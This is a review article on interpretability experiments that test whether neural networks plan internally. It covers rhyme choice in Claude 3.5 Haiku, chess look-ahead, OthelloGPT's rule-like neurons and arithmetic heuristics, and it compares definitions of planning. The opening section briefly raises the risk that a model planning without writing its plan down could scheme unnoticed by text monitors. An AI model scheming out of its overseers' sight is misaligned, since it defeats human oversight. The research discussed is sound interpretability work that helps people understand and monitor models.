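# Null results and heuristic explanations in the search for internal planning in neural networks

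## The claim that networks plan internally, and how it is tested

A neural network plans internally if it settles on a future output or state within its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) and this choice shapes what it produces on the way there. Unlike the step-by-step reasoning that many chatbots print before an answer, an internal plan can be detected only by measuring the network itself. The best-known claim of this kind is from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that a language model picked a rhyme word before writing the line that would end in it. Other researchers have reported that a chess network looks several moves ahead. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that such claims are worth testing because a model that plans without writing its plan down could scheme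 without alerting whoever monitors its text.

### How a transformer produces a word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters such as a line break. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and keeps one running vector for every token position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. A feed-forward block, also called an MLP, transforms the vector at one position without any input from the others. Both kinds add their results to the stream and leave what was there in place, so that, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out, the state after any layer is a plain sum:

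state after layer ℓ = starting vector for the token + everything that the heads and feed-forward blocks of layers 1 to ℓ have added

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which completes one forward pass. The software running the model then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts another pass.

Information in this arrangement travels only from earlier positions to later ones. If a model chooses "rabbit" at a line break, that choice can affect the rest of the line only if attention heads at later positions read it from the line break's stream, or if the words already generated reflect it. Experimenters therefore know to look for the choice in that stream and in those words.

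### Why next-token training leaves the question open

Training scores a network only on its prediction of each next token, but computation about later tokens can still improve that prediction, because the next token sometimes depends on the one after it. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" rather than "a", a model already needs some representation of "accountant".

Training also creates a more general incentive to prepare for later tokens. It adjusts a network's weights using gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would alter the error. Through attention, the error at a later position depends on what the network computed at earlier ones, so training adjusts the earlier computation partly to reduce later errors. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) writes the gradient as a sum, over every pair of positions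 i and j with j at or after i, of the effect that the weights used at i have on the error at j. The terms where j equals i reward predicting the next token, while those where j is greater than i reward computing information that is useful at later positions.

Wu and colleagues ask whether networks respond to that second reward. They use the term pre-caching for when a network computes something that doesn't help with the current token because it will help with later ones. The alternative, which they call breadcrumbs, is that the network does no preparation, and whatever helps with the current token happens to help with later tokens too. They test this with "myopic" training, which deletes the terms with j greater than i. They first built an artificial task in which each position supplies a random number x and the correct output is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding numbers. The sine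 of the current number doesn't help with the current output, but a small network does best by computing it immediately and letting later positions add up the results. A two-layer transformer reached an error of 0.0074 with ordinary training but 1.26 with myopic training, which is no better than always answering zero.

So transformers can learn to prepare for later tokens when a task requires it, but ordinary text seems to require much less preparation. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 design and measured a prediction loss of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training, which removes any incentive to prepare. A version that could not use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept most of the benefit of context. In the Pythia family, which they tested up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more as the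 models grew. Since all of these models are far smaller than current ones, the trend deserves more weight than the small gap in GPT-2.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe another way a network can contain information about the future without planning ahead. They call it circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at one position also runs at positions where it has no use.

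### Reading activations and changing them

The simplest instrument is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read specific information from a network's activations. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), for instance, uses probes to predict the rhyme of a couplet's second line from the activations at the line break, before the model has written that line. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, or at least predictable from them, but not that the network uses it. Hanna and Ameisen illustrate this with a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many future tokens from this model's activations, but nobody would say that the model plans.

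Finding out what information a network uses requires an intervention, such as activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from another. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) took pairs of nearly identical poems that called for different rhymes, copied the entire residual stream at the line break from one poem to the other, and checked whether the rhyme of the next line changed to match. If the output changes to match the patched activation, that activation carries information that affects the output. If the output doesn't change, the same information may still reach it from another position. *Position* (2026), a paper on the unstated assumptions of such methods, adds that a patch can also activate parallel circuits that were dormant in the normal run.

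Ablation removes part of a network, usually by setting it to zero. Hanna and Ameisen zeroed the internal features for words like "accountant" in Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, on prompts the models had correctly answered with "an", and the probability of "an" fell. Such a fall shows that the network relied on the removed part, provided that removing random parts does less damage. In their controls, random removals occasionally did damage too. When ablation changes nothing, another part of the network may have taken over the removed part's role.

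Steering adds or subtracts a direction in the activations to change the output in a chosen way. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" at 98% probability. When Lindsey and colleagues subtracted its representation of Texas and added the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" at 97%. To get "Constantinople", they had to add the representation of the Byzantine Empire at eight times its usual strength. Steering shows that a direction can control the output, but not that the network normally uses that direction, and stronger steering leaves more doubt that it does. The position at which steering is applied matters too, as Jacopin found that even random features affect the output most at the last position before a word, where a change acts on the output almost directly.

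All of this requires some idea of which directions to read or push. Single neurons are poor candidates, because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, and each neuron responds to several unrelated things. Sparse dictionary methods, most commonly sparse autoencoders, learn a large set of directions, called features, such that adding a few of them together approximately rebuilds any given activation. One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to phrases for "capital city" in Turkish, Hindi, Indonesian and German. A feature suggests what a network represents, but its label is a human interpretation of examples, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats features as candidates until a causal test supports them. The absence of a feature is only weak evidence that the network doesn't represent a concept, since the dictionary may have missed it.

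A transcoder applies the same idea to a computation instead of a state. It takes the input h of a feed-forward block, computes a list of features z = f(Wh + b) that is mostly zeros, and predicts the block's output from z with a second linear map. Replacing the blocks with transcoders gives a replacement model, in which researchers can trace how strongly one feature drives another and draw the result as an attribution graph. For the Dallas prompt, the graph has one path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" and another directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

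Such graphs describe the replacement model, which reproduces the original imperfectly. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report that their largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model matched the original's top next token on 50% of a varied set of prompts. Their method also takes the attention patterns as given, so a graph can show which information moved between positions but not why it moved. Researchers therefore have to treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening in the original model.

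### The rhyme experiment

The poetry study followed this procedure. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Choosing the most likely token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers considered two ways the model might have arrived at the rhyme. Under improvisation, the model writes the start of the line without regard for the rhyme, then finds a last word that fits both the sense and the sound. Under planning, it chooses the last word first and writes a line that leads to it. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, the team expected improvisation, with two parallel paths in the model, one to make the final word fit the sense and the other to make it rhyme.

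The attribution graph, which used a transcoder with 30 million features, traced "rabbit" back to the newline token between the two lines. Features on the word "it" activated features for the rhyming sound, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. The graph continued from the newline to a feature that promoted the output "rabbit" just before the rhyme.

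*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* next reports interventions at the newline. With the second line fixed up to "starving", the model originally gave "rabbit" a probability of 81% and "habit" 19%. Suppressing the "rabbit" features raised "habit" to 95%. Replacing the features for the "it" sound with features for an "ee" sound made "chimpanzee" the most likely next word, at 42%. The researchers also varied the location of the intervention, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting a "green" feature from a different poem at one token after another. The probability of "green" rose only when they intervened at the newline.

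A word chosen early might still not affect the words that come before it. To test this, the team suppressed the "rabbit" features and let the model continue from "His hunger was". It wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". The words leading up to the rhyme changed along with the rhyme, which is harder to explain as improvisation than any of the other results.

They then had the model write the entire second line 500 times for each condition. Without intervention, 34% of lines ended in "habit", 34% in "it" and 22% in "rabbit", which looks more like several candidates than one settled plan. Suppressing "rabbit" cut that ending to 2%, but "habit" also fell, to 26%, while "it" rose to 44% and the remaining lines had various other endings. When "rabbit" and "habit" were both suppressed and "green" was injected, 73% of lines ended in "green", including "freeing it from the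 garden's green". In a random sample of 25 poems, the injected word ended the line in 70% of cases.

The evidence is causal and comes from a model that was in commercial use, but it is narrow. Most of the detail concerns one couplet, the interventions often used strengths of five to fifteen times a feature's normal maximum, and planned-word features appeared in only about half of the poems examined. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs and say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

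Jacopin has since identified two requirements for the claim that a model plans. The intervention must work at the newline, several tokens before the rhyme, and features for the coming rhyme must be active there before the model writes the line. An intervention that works only at a position right next to the rhyme is compatible with improvisation, because steering there simply makes the model output a particular word. Most of the later null results in language models concern one of these two requirements.

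The rival view is that simple rules, applied afresh at each step, could produce the same verse. One rule keeps the sound of the previous line's ending available, another detects that the line is nearly over, and others favour words that suit carrots and hunger. Together they produce "rabbit" when the last word is due, and nothing earlier in the line depends on that word. Some evidence supports this view. *What's the plan?* (2026) notes that fairly simple poetry generators could rhyme and keep rhythm long before current models. Claude 3.5 Haiku itself adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate rule for its last digit. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, Rofin and colleagues found that the features most helpful for predicting tokens up to five steps ahead were mainly ones that serve the immediate next token, which fits the breadcrumbs account. Step-by-step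 rules do not readily explain "a powerful habit", where a change at the newline altered words that came before the rhyme was due.

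## What counts as planning, and the ways it can be missing

Two teams can run the same experiment on the same model and disagree about whether it plans, because they define planning differently. The definitions for language models start from two elements of the rhyme study, an early representation of a later word and an effect of that representation on the words in between. They differ in what counts as evidence for each element, and one doesn't require an effect on the words in between.

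### Definitions for language models

Hanna and Ameisen count a model that has read n tokens as planning only if it does both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, the model has an internal representation of some token or concept t that causes it to produce t at position n + k, with k greater than 1. The next token does not count because every language model has to compute it before writing it. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to produce a context that licenses t, meaning words after which t fits. They call this backward because the model works back from t to the words that should precede it.

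*What's the plan?* uses the same two terms more loosely. Forward planning is creating a representation at an earlier position that encodes properties of a later token, and backward planning is using that representation to generate the tokens in between. A probe alone could establish this kind of forward planning. The paper requires a causal effect only for what it calls successful planning, in which the early representation helps cause the later token and the tokens in between make that token more likely. The goal can also be less specific than a single word. A model that has settled on the sound "-ight" without choosing between "night" and "light" already has a goal.

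Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the idea into a procedure that software can mostly carry out. It labels one feature at one position and has two parts:

- **Future-token encoding.** Each feature adds a direction to the residual stream. The researchers convert that direction into a score for every token in the vocabulary, as the model does with its final vector. If a later token of the output is among the top K scores (the top ten in their worked examples), the feature encodes that token.
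- **Precursor influence.** The researchers subtract the feature's direction, multiplied by a strength α, and let the model write the rest again. For some value of α, the next token must change, at least one token between it and the target must change, and the target must disappear from the text.

A feature with both properties counts as planning. If a feature encodes a later token but affects the output only immediately before that token, it counts as improvisation.

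Nainani and colleagues accept any change to the words leading up to the target, even a random one. Hanna and Ameisen require those words to suit the target, and *What's the plan?* requires the same for successful planning. That paper gives an example from Google's Gemma 2 9B, which followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", the model wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The words "bathed in a golden" lead to "light" far more readily than the original wording does.

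The two papers that require a fit measure it differently. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line of the couplet in view and steered the model towards a new rhyme. They then removed the last word from two versions of the second line, one written normally and one written under steering, and had the model complete each. If the steered line prepared for the new rhyme, the model should complete it with that rhyme more often. *What’s the plan?* removes the first line and checks whether the model still ends the second with the intended sound more often than chance. Only the wording of the second line can then point to the rhyme, so this test may detect weak preparation that the first line would otherwise mask. It may also count a shared subject as preparation, since a couplet about evening tends towards "night" anyway. Both teams tested Qwen-3 models on couplets, but only *What’s the plan?* reported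 clear backward planning. The choice of test probably explains part of that disagreement.

*Where's the Plan?* concerns only where information about the coming rhyme is located, not the words leading up to it. A position and layer hold a planning-compatible representation if a probe there predicts the rhyme substantially better than probes at other positions. They are a causally active planning site if replacing the activation there with one from a run with a different rhyme shifts the output towards that different rhyme.

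A site of this kind is weaker evidence of planning than its name suggests. Any model that rhymes with "fright" has to read that word, so even a model that only improvises has an active site at the end of the first line. A site at the line break is more interesting, but a model that improvises could also copy the sound there and not use it until it generates the last word.

### Look-ahead and search in chess

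In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The engine normally combines this network with a separate program that explores possible continuations, but they used the network alone. It takes in a position and gives a probability for every legal move.

Jenner and colleagues describe look-ahead as reasoning about future moves to choose the present one. In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook delivers checkmate on h4. A network that looks ahead would represent the rook's arrival on h4 and play the knight move because of it. A heuristic would instead respond only to the current board, for example by attacking two pieces at once with a knight whenever the position allows. To make heuristics a less likely explanation,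 they kept only puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not.

They use "search" only for comparing several lines of play, and they did not test whether the network does this. A follow-up, *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, reports evidence that the network considers more than one sequence of moves.

In look-ahead, unlike forward planning, a possible future affects the present choice without committing the network to that future. The chess network outputs only the present move and starts afresh when it receives the next position, so its representation of the rook move never has to cause a rook move later. A rhyming model can do the opposite, settling early on a word that has no effect on the rest of the line. Finding look-ahead in chess therefore gives little evidence about whether language models hold on to a target, as does finding an early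 rhyme about whether they work back from one.

### Three hard cases

Causal tests, like probes, can give misleading results on Hanna and Ameisen's imagined model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. If the model has a feature for even numbers, removing it would change the next number and the one after it, and eliminate 8 from the output. The numbers before 8 also make 8 a natural continuation. Both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions therefore hold if read loosely.

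This case doesn't count as planning because the feature represents even numbers in general rather than 8 specifically. If researchers could change only the representation of 8, the 4 and 6 before it would stay the same. The same mistake is possible with poems, because a feature for a gloomy mood could produce both the word "night" and the dark imagery leading up to it. Nainani and colleagues avoid some of these mistakes by drawing no conclusion when a feature promotes two future tokens equally.

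The definitions differ more sharply on the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". Suppose a model already represents Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing this representation stops it from writing "Austin" after "is". Under Hanna and Ameisen's definitions, this is forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was. Nainani and colleagues' procedure would label the same feature as improvisation, since it affects the later word without changing the one before it. Neither label fits well, because the model has looked up a fact before needing it, which is closer to what Wu and colleagues call pre-caching.

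The hardest case is the choice of "an" before "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen count it as simple planning, and *What's the plan?* treats the choice of article in answers to questions as backward planning. Read literally, Nainani and colleagues' definition excludes it, because no token comes between "an" and "accountant" that could change. But they describe their criteria as working at any distance.

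One way to explain the "an" result without planning is that the direction for "accountant" happens to overlap with the direction that promotes "an", so the feature raises the article's probability without any further computation. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the "accountant" features while freezing all the others, which left only the direct effect on the output. Removing the features then did less damage, and strengthening them hurt as often as it helped. Most of the effect must therefore pass through intermediate features, including ones that promote "a" or "an".

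The other explanation is that the model stores "an accountant" as a single unit. Writing "an" would then be no more of a plan than writing the first piece of a long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply with a second task, in which the model reads that there were 5 dogs but 4 went away and has to continue "Now there". The right continuation is "is 1", and choosing "is" over "are" depends on the subtraction. They find it much less plausible that a model stores "is 1 dog left" as a unit.

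The reply is good but incomplete, because "is 1" is itself a common pair of words that a model could store. Even so, the model would have to work out that the answer is 1 before writing the verb, which is a real computation about a later token. Whether preparing one token ahead counts as planning is mostly a matter of terminology, but it is much less than choosing a rhyme and building a line towards it.

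### Seven kinds of negative finding

Qwen-3 models with fewer than 8 billion parameters mostly get the verb in the dog task wrong. They write "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb. Several different failures could produce this sentence:

- The model may not work out the number until the number is due.
- It may work it out earlier but store it where nothing reads it.
- The early result may determine the later "1" without ever affecting the verb.
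- It may affect the verb but lose to the more common "are".

Calling all of these an absence of planning would hide their differences. The table lists seven kinds of negative finding, each with the observation that distinguishes it from the one below.

| Negative finding | What researchers observe | What would point to the next row instead |
|---|---|---|
| No representation | Neither probes nor interventions find the future word or move before it is due | A probe reads it early, and better than a suitable baseline |
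| Represented but unused | A probe reads it early, but replacing the activation leaves the later output unchanged | Replacing the activation changes the later output |
| Target without preparation | The later word changes, but the words before it stay the same or suit it no better | The earlier words change to suit the new target, at least over a short distance |
| Only a few steps deep | Preparation appears at short distances and vanishes at longer ones | The network does represent the longer plan, which takes effect once researchers weaken a competing influence |
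| Computed but overruled | The output goes against a plan that the network represents, and weakening the competitor restores the plan | The output agrees with the supposed plan, but a rule that ignores the future predicts it equally well |
| Explained by simpler rules | The rule also predicts the response to interventions and the behaviour in unfamiliar cases | The same test also misses planning where other evidence has established it |
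| Test too weak to detect it | The test fails on a known example of planning | |

The same wrong output can have different causes in models of different sizes. On the article task, Hanna and Ameisen took prompts on which a model had wrongly chosen "a" and multiplied its features for the planned word by five. In the 4B and 8B models, this made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features didn't help. These models therefore had a link from noun to article, but it was too weak, and the more common "a" overruled it. The failures also came partly from an earlier step, because these models had far fewer planned-word features active on the prompts they got wrong than on those they got right. The smallest models seldom had any active, which suggests that they lacked the representation altogether.

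Nainani and colleagues found a clearer case of overruling in the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which has no instruction training. The model had to write code for a formula containing the factor (n + 2). It had features for the "2" it needed, but also features for a minus sign from a wrong formula, and it wrote the wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct one. Without this intervention, the model would have seemed never to use its representation of the "2".

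It is also difficult to show that a model doesn't use a representation. Hanna and Ameisen had models continue a story with a sentence introducing an animal. In Meta's Llama-3 8B, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted which of four common animals would appear, with a score of 0.6 to 0.7 where 1 is perfect. They then replaced the activations at that position, in every layer, with those from a prompt that led to a different animal. In every model they tested this way, the new animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases. The last position of the prompt thus has little control over the choice, but the models could still read relevant information from earlier positions. Hanna and Ameisen doubt that the models are planning here, partly because the words leading up to the animal, such as "a small, curious", could precede almost any animal.

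Simple rules are the hardest alternative to exclude, because a rule can depend on the same squares or words as a plan. A chess network might have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 works when the enemy king is in the corner and a rook can reach h4. Changing the activations for h4 would alter its choice even if it never represented the sequence of moves. A better test is a position where an enemy piece can block the checkmate in a way that never occurred in training. A network that follows the line of play to its end should reject the sacrifice, while one that has stored the pattern should still play it. The boundary between rules and planning is gradual, because a rule that covers enough pieces and squares starts to resemble a general procedure.

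Tests for planning are also often weak. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 programming problems that the instruction-trained Gemma 2 2B had solved, and could classify 24 as either planning or improvisation. They left a case unclassified if the target word already appeared in the prompt, because the model might be attending to it there, or if steering made the output incoherent. In one case, a steering strength of 100 turned the rest of a program into repetitions of "the". Their procedure also assumes that a plan contains features that directly promote the planned token, so it would miss a plan in another form. For instance, in Hanna and Ameisen's Spanish task, the few planned-word features they found responded to the English word for the noun.

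Researchers can sometimes detect such a blind spot. Chinese places a measure word between a number and a noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle". Hanna and Ameisen often found no features for the particular measure word a model was about to write. Yet when they swapped the planned noun's features for those of another noun, the model wrote the new noun's measure word in up to 52% of cases, and freezing the later features roughly halved the effect. Part of the noun's influence therefore passed through something between the noun and the measure word, even where the transcoders had not isolated it.

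A more direct check is to run the same test on a model that other evidence shows to plan. Nainani and colleagues could not do this for rhyme, because the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku are not public. Their procedure did find planning in some of Gemma's code, so its failure to find any in Gemma's version of the carrot couplet is some evidence that Gemma did not plan the rhyme.

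## Collections of simple rules as a rival explanation

Behaviour that looks planned could come from a bag of heuristics, a large collection of simple rules that each respond to a few features of the input and add a little support to certain outputs. The network produces the output with the most total support, without any single rule computing the answer or any overall procedure coordinating the rules. The best-studied example is OthelloGPT, a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello.

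### How OthelloGPT computes the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change to the player's colour, so the colour of the disc on a square can depend on much of the game so far.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer, 25-million-parameter model on move lists from random legal games of Othello. The model never saw a board or the rules, but its predictions were legal more than 99% of the time. Probes could read the contents of each square from its activations. As Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, later researchers reached over 99% accuracy with linear probes by asking whether a disc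 belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). Editing the activations along the directions these probes found changed which moves the model predicted, so the model uses this internal representation of the board.

A person would work out the board position by replaying the game one move at a time. OthelloGPT cannot do this, because a game lasts up to 60 moves and the model has only eight layers. It also cannot start from the finished board of the previous move, because that board exists only in the later layers, too late for the layers that compute the next board to use. A 2024 interim report concluded that the model instead uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board and often wrong by itself.

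A companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, works through one of these rules. Letters label the rows from the top and numbers label the columns, so B4, C4 and D4 lie directly below A4, which is on the top edge. In one game, a player has just placed a disc on A4. After the first layer, the model gives C4 roughly equal chances of being "mine" or "theirs". After the second, it has correctly settled on "theirs". Part of this change comes from a single neuron with the following rule:

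if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs"

The check on B4 relies on attention heads in the first layer, which carry information about whether anyone has played there. If nobody has, another neuron becomes active and suppresses the one that applies the rule.

The rule is only a guess, because it ignores the colours of the discs and what lies at the far end of the line. Across 50 games, the note found six in which B4 or C4 was empty, and the neuron correctly stayed inactive. In another seven, both squares were occupied but at least one should have been "mine". The neuron fired anyway, and later layers had to correct the board. Even in the original game, the rule accounted for only 20–25% of the change to C4 between the two layers.

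The 2024 report describes something similar for the step from board to legal moves. It identified 610 neurons that almost perfectly recognise sets of disc patterns that make a particular move legal. The team's best guess was that the whole model is a bag of independent heuristics, but they could not rule out that it had also learned a single compact algorithm.

OthelloGPT doesn't need to plan. The legal moves depend only on the current board, and the training games were random, so there was no strategy to learn. The model shows that a transformer can do a complicated task accurately without an obvious compact procedure. This result is about algorithms in general and applies to planning only by analogy.

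### Later evidence for and against

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicted its activity from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, where the model computes legal moves, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. When the researchers replaced such neurons with the output of their trees, the model still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the neurons altogether reduced its accuracy much more.

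They also tested individual patterns by removing, for each square, the neurons that, according to the trees, detect one particular line of discs that makes a move there legal. On the 48 squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that line made it legal, but in only 0.76% of positions where a different line did. The neurons therefore do roughly what the trees describe. But in about two thirds of the first group of positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability. Either overlapping rules or a separate mechanism that the trees don't capture would explain this.

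In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) found a part of the model that looks more systematic. Many attention heads copy the colour of each disc from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. A simple simulation of this copying agreed with the model's attention layers on 82% of occupied squares. The same copying procedure covers the whole board, which makes it closer to a compact algorithm than a separate rule for A4 would be.

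Maar then tested whether individual neurons flip discs according to rules that each specify a direction, the number of discs to flip and the disc at the end of the line. For each move, he kept only the neurons whose rules applied and set the rest to their average activity. In most layers, the model did no better at flipping the right discs than when he set every neuron to its average. He calls this mild evidence against the bag-of-heuristics account, but warns that he tested a narrow set of rules and may have had a bug in his code. His rules were also stricter than the A4 rule, which doesn't check the end of the line. The result counts against a set of clean, correct rules, but much less against many rough, overlapping ones.

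OthelloGPT's mistakes fit rough rules fairly well. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58. They also describe an earlier study in which a version trained on championship games could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of that version's moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. The version trained on random games did not have this weakness, so the training data can determine how well a network's solution holds up in unfamiliar games.

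### Arithmetic without a single procedure

Language models also seem to use collections of rules for arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied four open models: Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. The models had to complete problems such as "226 – 68 =" without writing out intermediate steps.

In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign, where feed-forward blocks in the second half of the network produce the answer. When Nikankin and colleagues replaced all activity outside this circuit with its average, the model kept 96% of its performance. For each of the four arithmetic operations, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough.

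Most of these neurons respond to a recognisable numerical pattern. One is active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raises the probability of numbers in that range. Some others respond when the first number is even. The researchers could assign 91% of the important neurons to such types. Removing all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on problems that fitted the type by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and reduced it less on other problems. The effect was much larger when they removed neurons from several types that fitted the same problem. In Pythia, removing 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

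The errors also suggest that answers depend on the combined support of many rules. On average, more neurons applied to the problems Llama 3 8B got wrong than to those it got right, but their combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker. In Pythia, the rules were already the main mechanism at the earliest training checkpoint with good arithmetic. They developed gradually from there, with no sign of a different method replacing them.

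Nikankin and colleagues defined the types of rule themselves, so the categories reflect patterns that people easily recognise. The models they studied also read numbers of up to three digits as single tokens, which makes the column method taught in schools hard to apply. A model that reads one digit at a time might learn something closer to that method.

### Written look-ahead in Tic-Tac-Toe

Tic-Tac-Toe is a better test for planning, because the best move depends on how the opponent can reply. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play it, rewarding them for choosing good moves after writing out their reasoning. The strongest, Qwen2.5 1.5B, found the best move on 8% of boards before training and about 76% after. In a version of the experiment that kept the test boards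 and all their rotations and reflections out of training, it scored 72% on the test boards and 73% on the training boards, so it had learned more than a list of memorised positions.

Nagar and Tan used probes to find out what had changed inside the model. Even before training, the probes could perfectly read whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. They were much worse at reading the strategic situation, such as whether a player had to block or could force a win, and training made no difference to this, although play had improved greatly. The score was 0.69 before training and 0.68 after, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

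The model's choices also depended on how the board was oriented. On two boards that differed only by a rotation or reflection, it chose corresponding moves 57% of the time. Rules tied to particular squares, like the A4 rule in Othello, would produce this inconsistency. But some of it must come from ordinary mistakes, because on boards with a single best move, the model found that move only 62% of the time.

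The model's written reasoning sometimes contained explicit look-ahead, but on one board this look-ahead did not match the position. Playing O, the model wrote that taking the right-hand square of the middle row would force X to block in the centre, and that O should therefore make this move to force a win. X already occupied the centre and was going to win on the next turn whichever of the two empty squares O took. Nagar and Tan count the chosen move as optimal, but the only alternative was equally good.

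These results don't rule out planning during the written reasoning. Nagar and Tan ran their probes at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so they would have missed a plan that the model formed while writing. They also patched activations at the answer position. Patching late in the network made the model choose the best move for a different board in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 10 without patching. Patching at three earlier layers had no effect. This shows where information about the board determines the move, but not whether the model chose the move through rules or search.

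### The argument from heuristics to planning

The argument that apparent planning is really heuristics has four premises:

1. Networks often solve tasks that have exact rules with many local heuristics instead of a compact procedure.
2. Networks that appear to plan have similar designs and training, so they probably work in the same way.
3. Local heuristics could produce the results that researchers interpret as planning.
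4. If heuristics and planning explain the results equally well, heuristics are the better explanation because they are simpler.

The Othello and arithmetic studies support the first premise well, at least for the models they tested. The similar design of other networks is a weaker reason to expect the same mechanism in them, because what a network learns also depends on its task. Neither predicting legal Othello moves nor computing sums requires a network to compare possible futures. A small transformer learned to prepare for later tokens in the sine task of Wu and colleagues, where preparation was the best solution.

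Heuristics could explain the results of some planning experiments better than others. They can easily explain a successful probe, because a rule that recognises a familiar tactic also carries information about the moves that usually follow. In chess, researchers still dispute whether a network follows a line of play or recognises such a tactic. The change to "a powerful habit" in the rhyme experiment is harder to explain. It would require a rule that links the early representation of the rhyme to the words that lead up to the rhyme, and such a rule would already do part of what planning does.

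The appeal to simplicity is the weakest step in the argument for heuristics. Each heuristic is simple, but thousands of them are not simpler than a short procedure. A programmer could write the rules for legal Othello moves in a few dozen lines of code. A better reason to expect heuristics is that training can add them gradually, each reducing the error a little, while a search procedure may be of little use until most of its parts work together. The gradual development of arithmetic in Pythia fits this explanation, though it doesn't show that training can never produce a search.

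### When many rules amount to an algorithm

A collection of simple rules can also be an algorithm. In a computer chip that adds numbers, each component performs a tiny operation on a few bits, and no single component adds the numbers. Someone who examined the components one at a time would find only local rules. The same could be true of any procedure that runs in parallel through a fixed number of layers.

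The same is true of the arithmetic heuristics. Suppose one rule limits the answer to 226 – 68 to numbers between 150 and 180, another requires the last digit to be 8, and a third requires a remainder of 2 after division by 3. Only 158 satisfies all three. A model with a complete set of such rules would have an exact method of subtraction.

An algorithm therefore differs from a bag of heuristics in how regular and complete its rules are. If all the rules follow from a short description, such as the same check for every square and direction, the network has effectively learned an algorithm and stored many copies of its steps. The A4 rule omits part of the condition for flipping discs, and some arithmetic neurons stay inactive on problems that fit their pattern, so both look more like heuristics. The copying of disc colours that Maar found is more regular.

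To plan, a network must also use the result of one rule as the input to another, so that it builds a sequence of future moves and can change its present choice because of where that sequence leads. Rules that go directly from a board to a move would not do this, however many there were.

Heuristics and planning also lead to different predictions for unfamiliar positions where familiar local features point to the wrong move, as in the example of the knight sacrifice whose checkmate can be blocked. A new position alone isn't enough to tell them apart, because almost every long game of Othello is new to OthelloGPT, and the model's simple rules still combine to give legal moves. Success on familiar problems can also come from a shortcut, as with path-star graphs, a path-finding puzzle.

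Another test is how performance changes with the length of a line of play. A network that works through one future move at a time should handle lines up to a certain length and fail on longer ones, however common they are. For a network that relies on heuristics, familiarity should matter more than length, so it might solve a long combination that was common in training and miss a short one that was rare.

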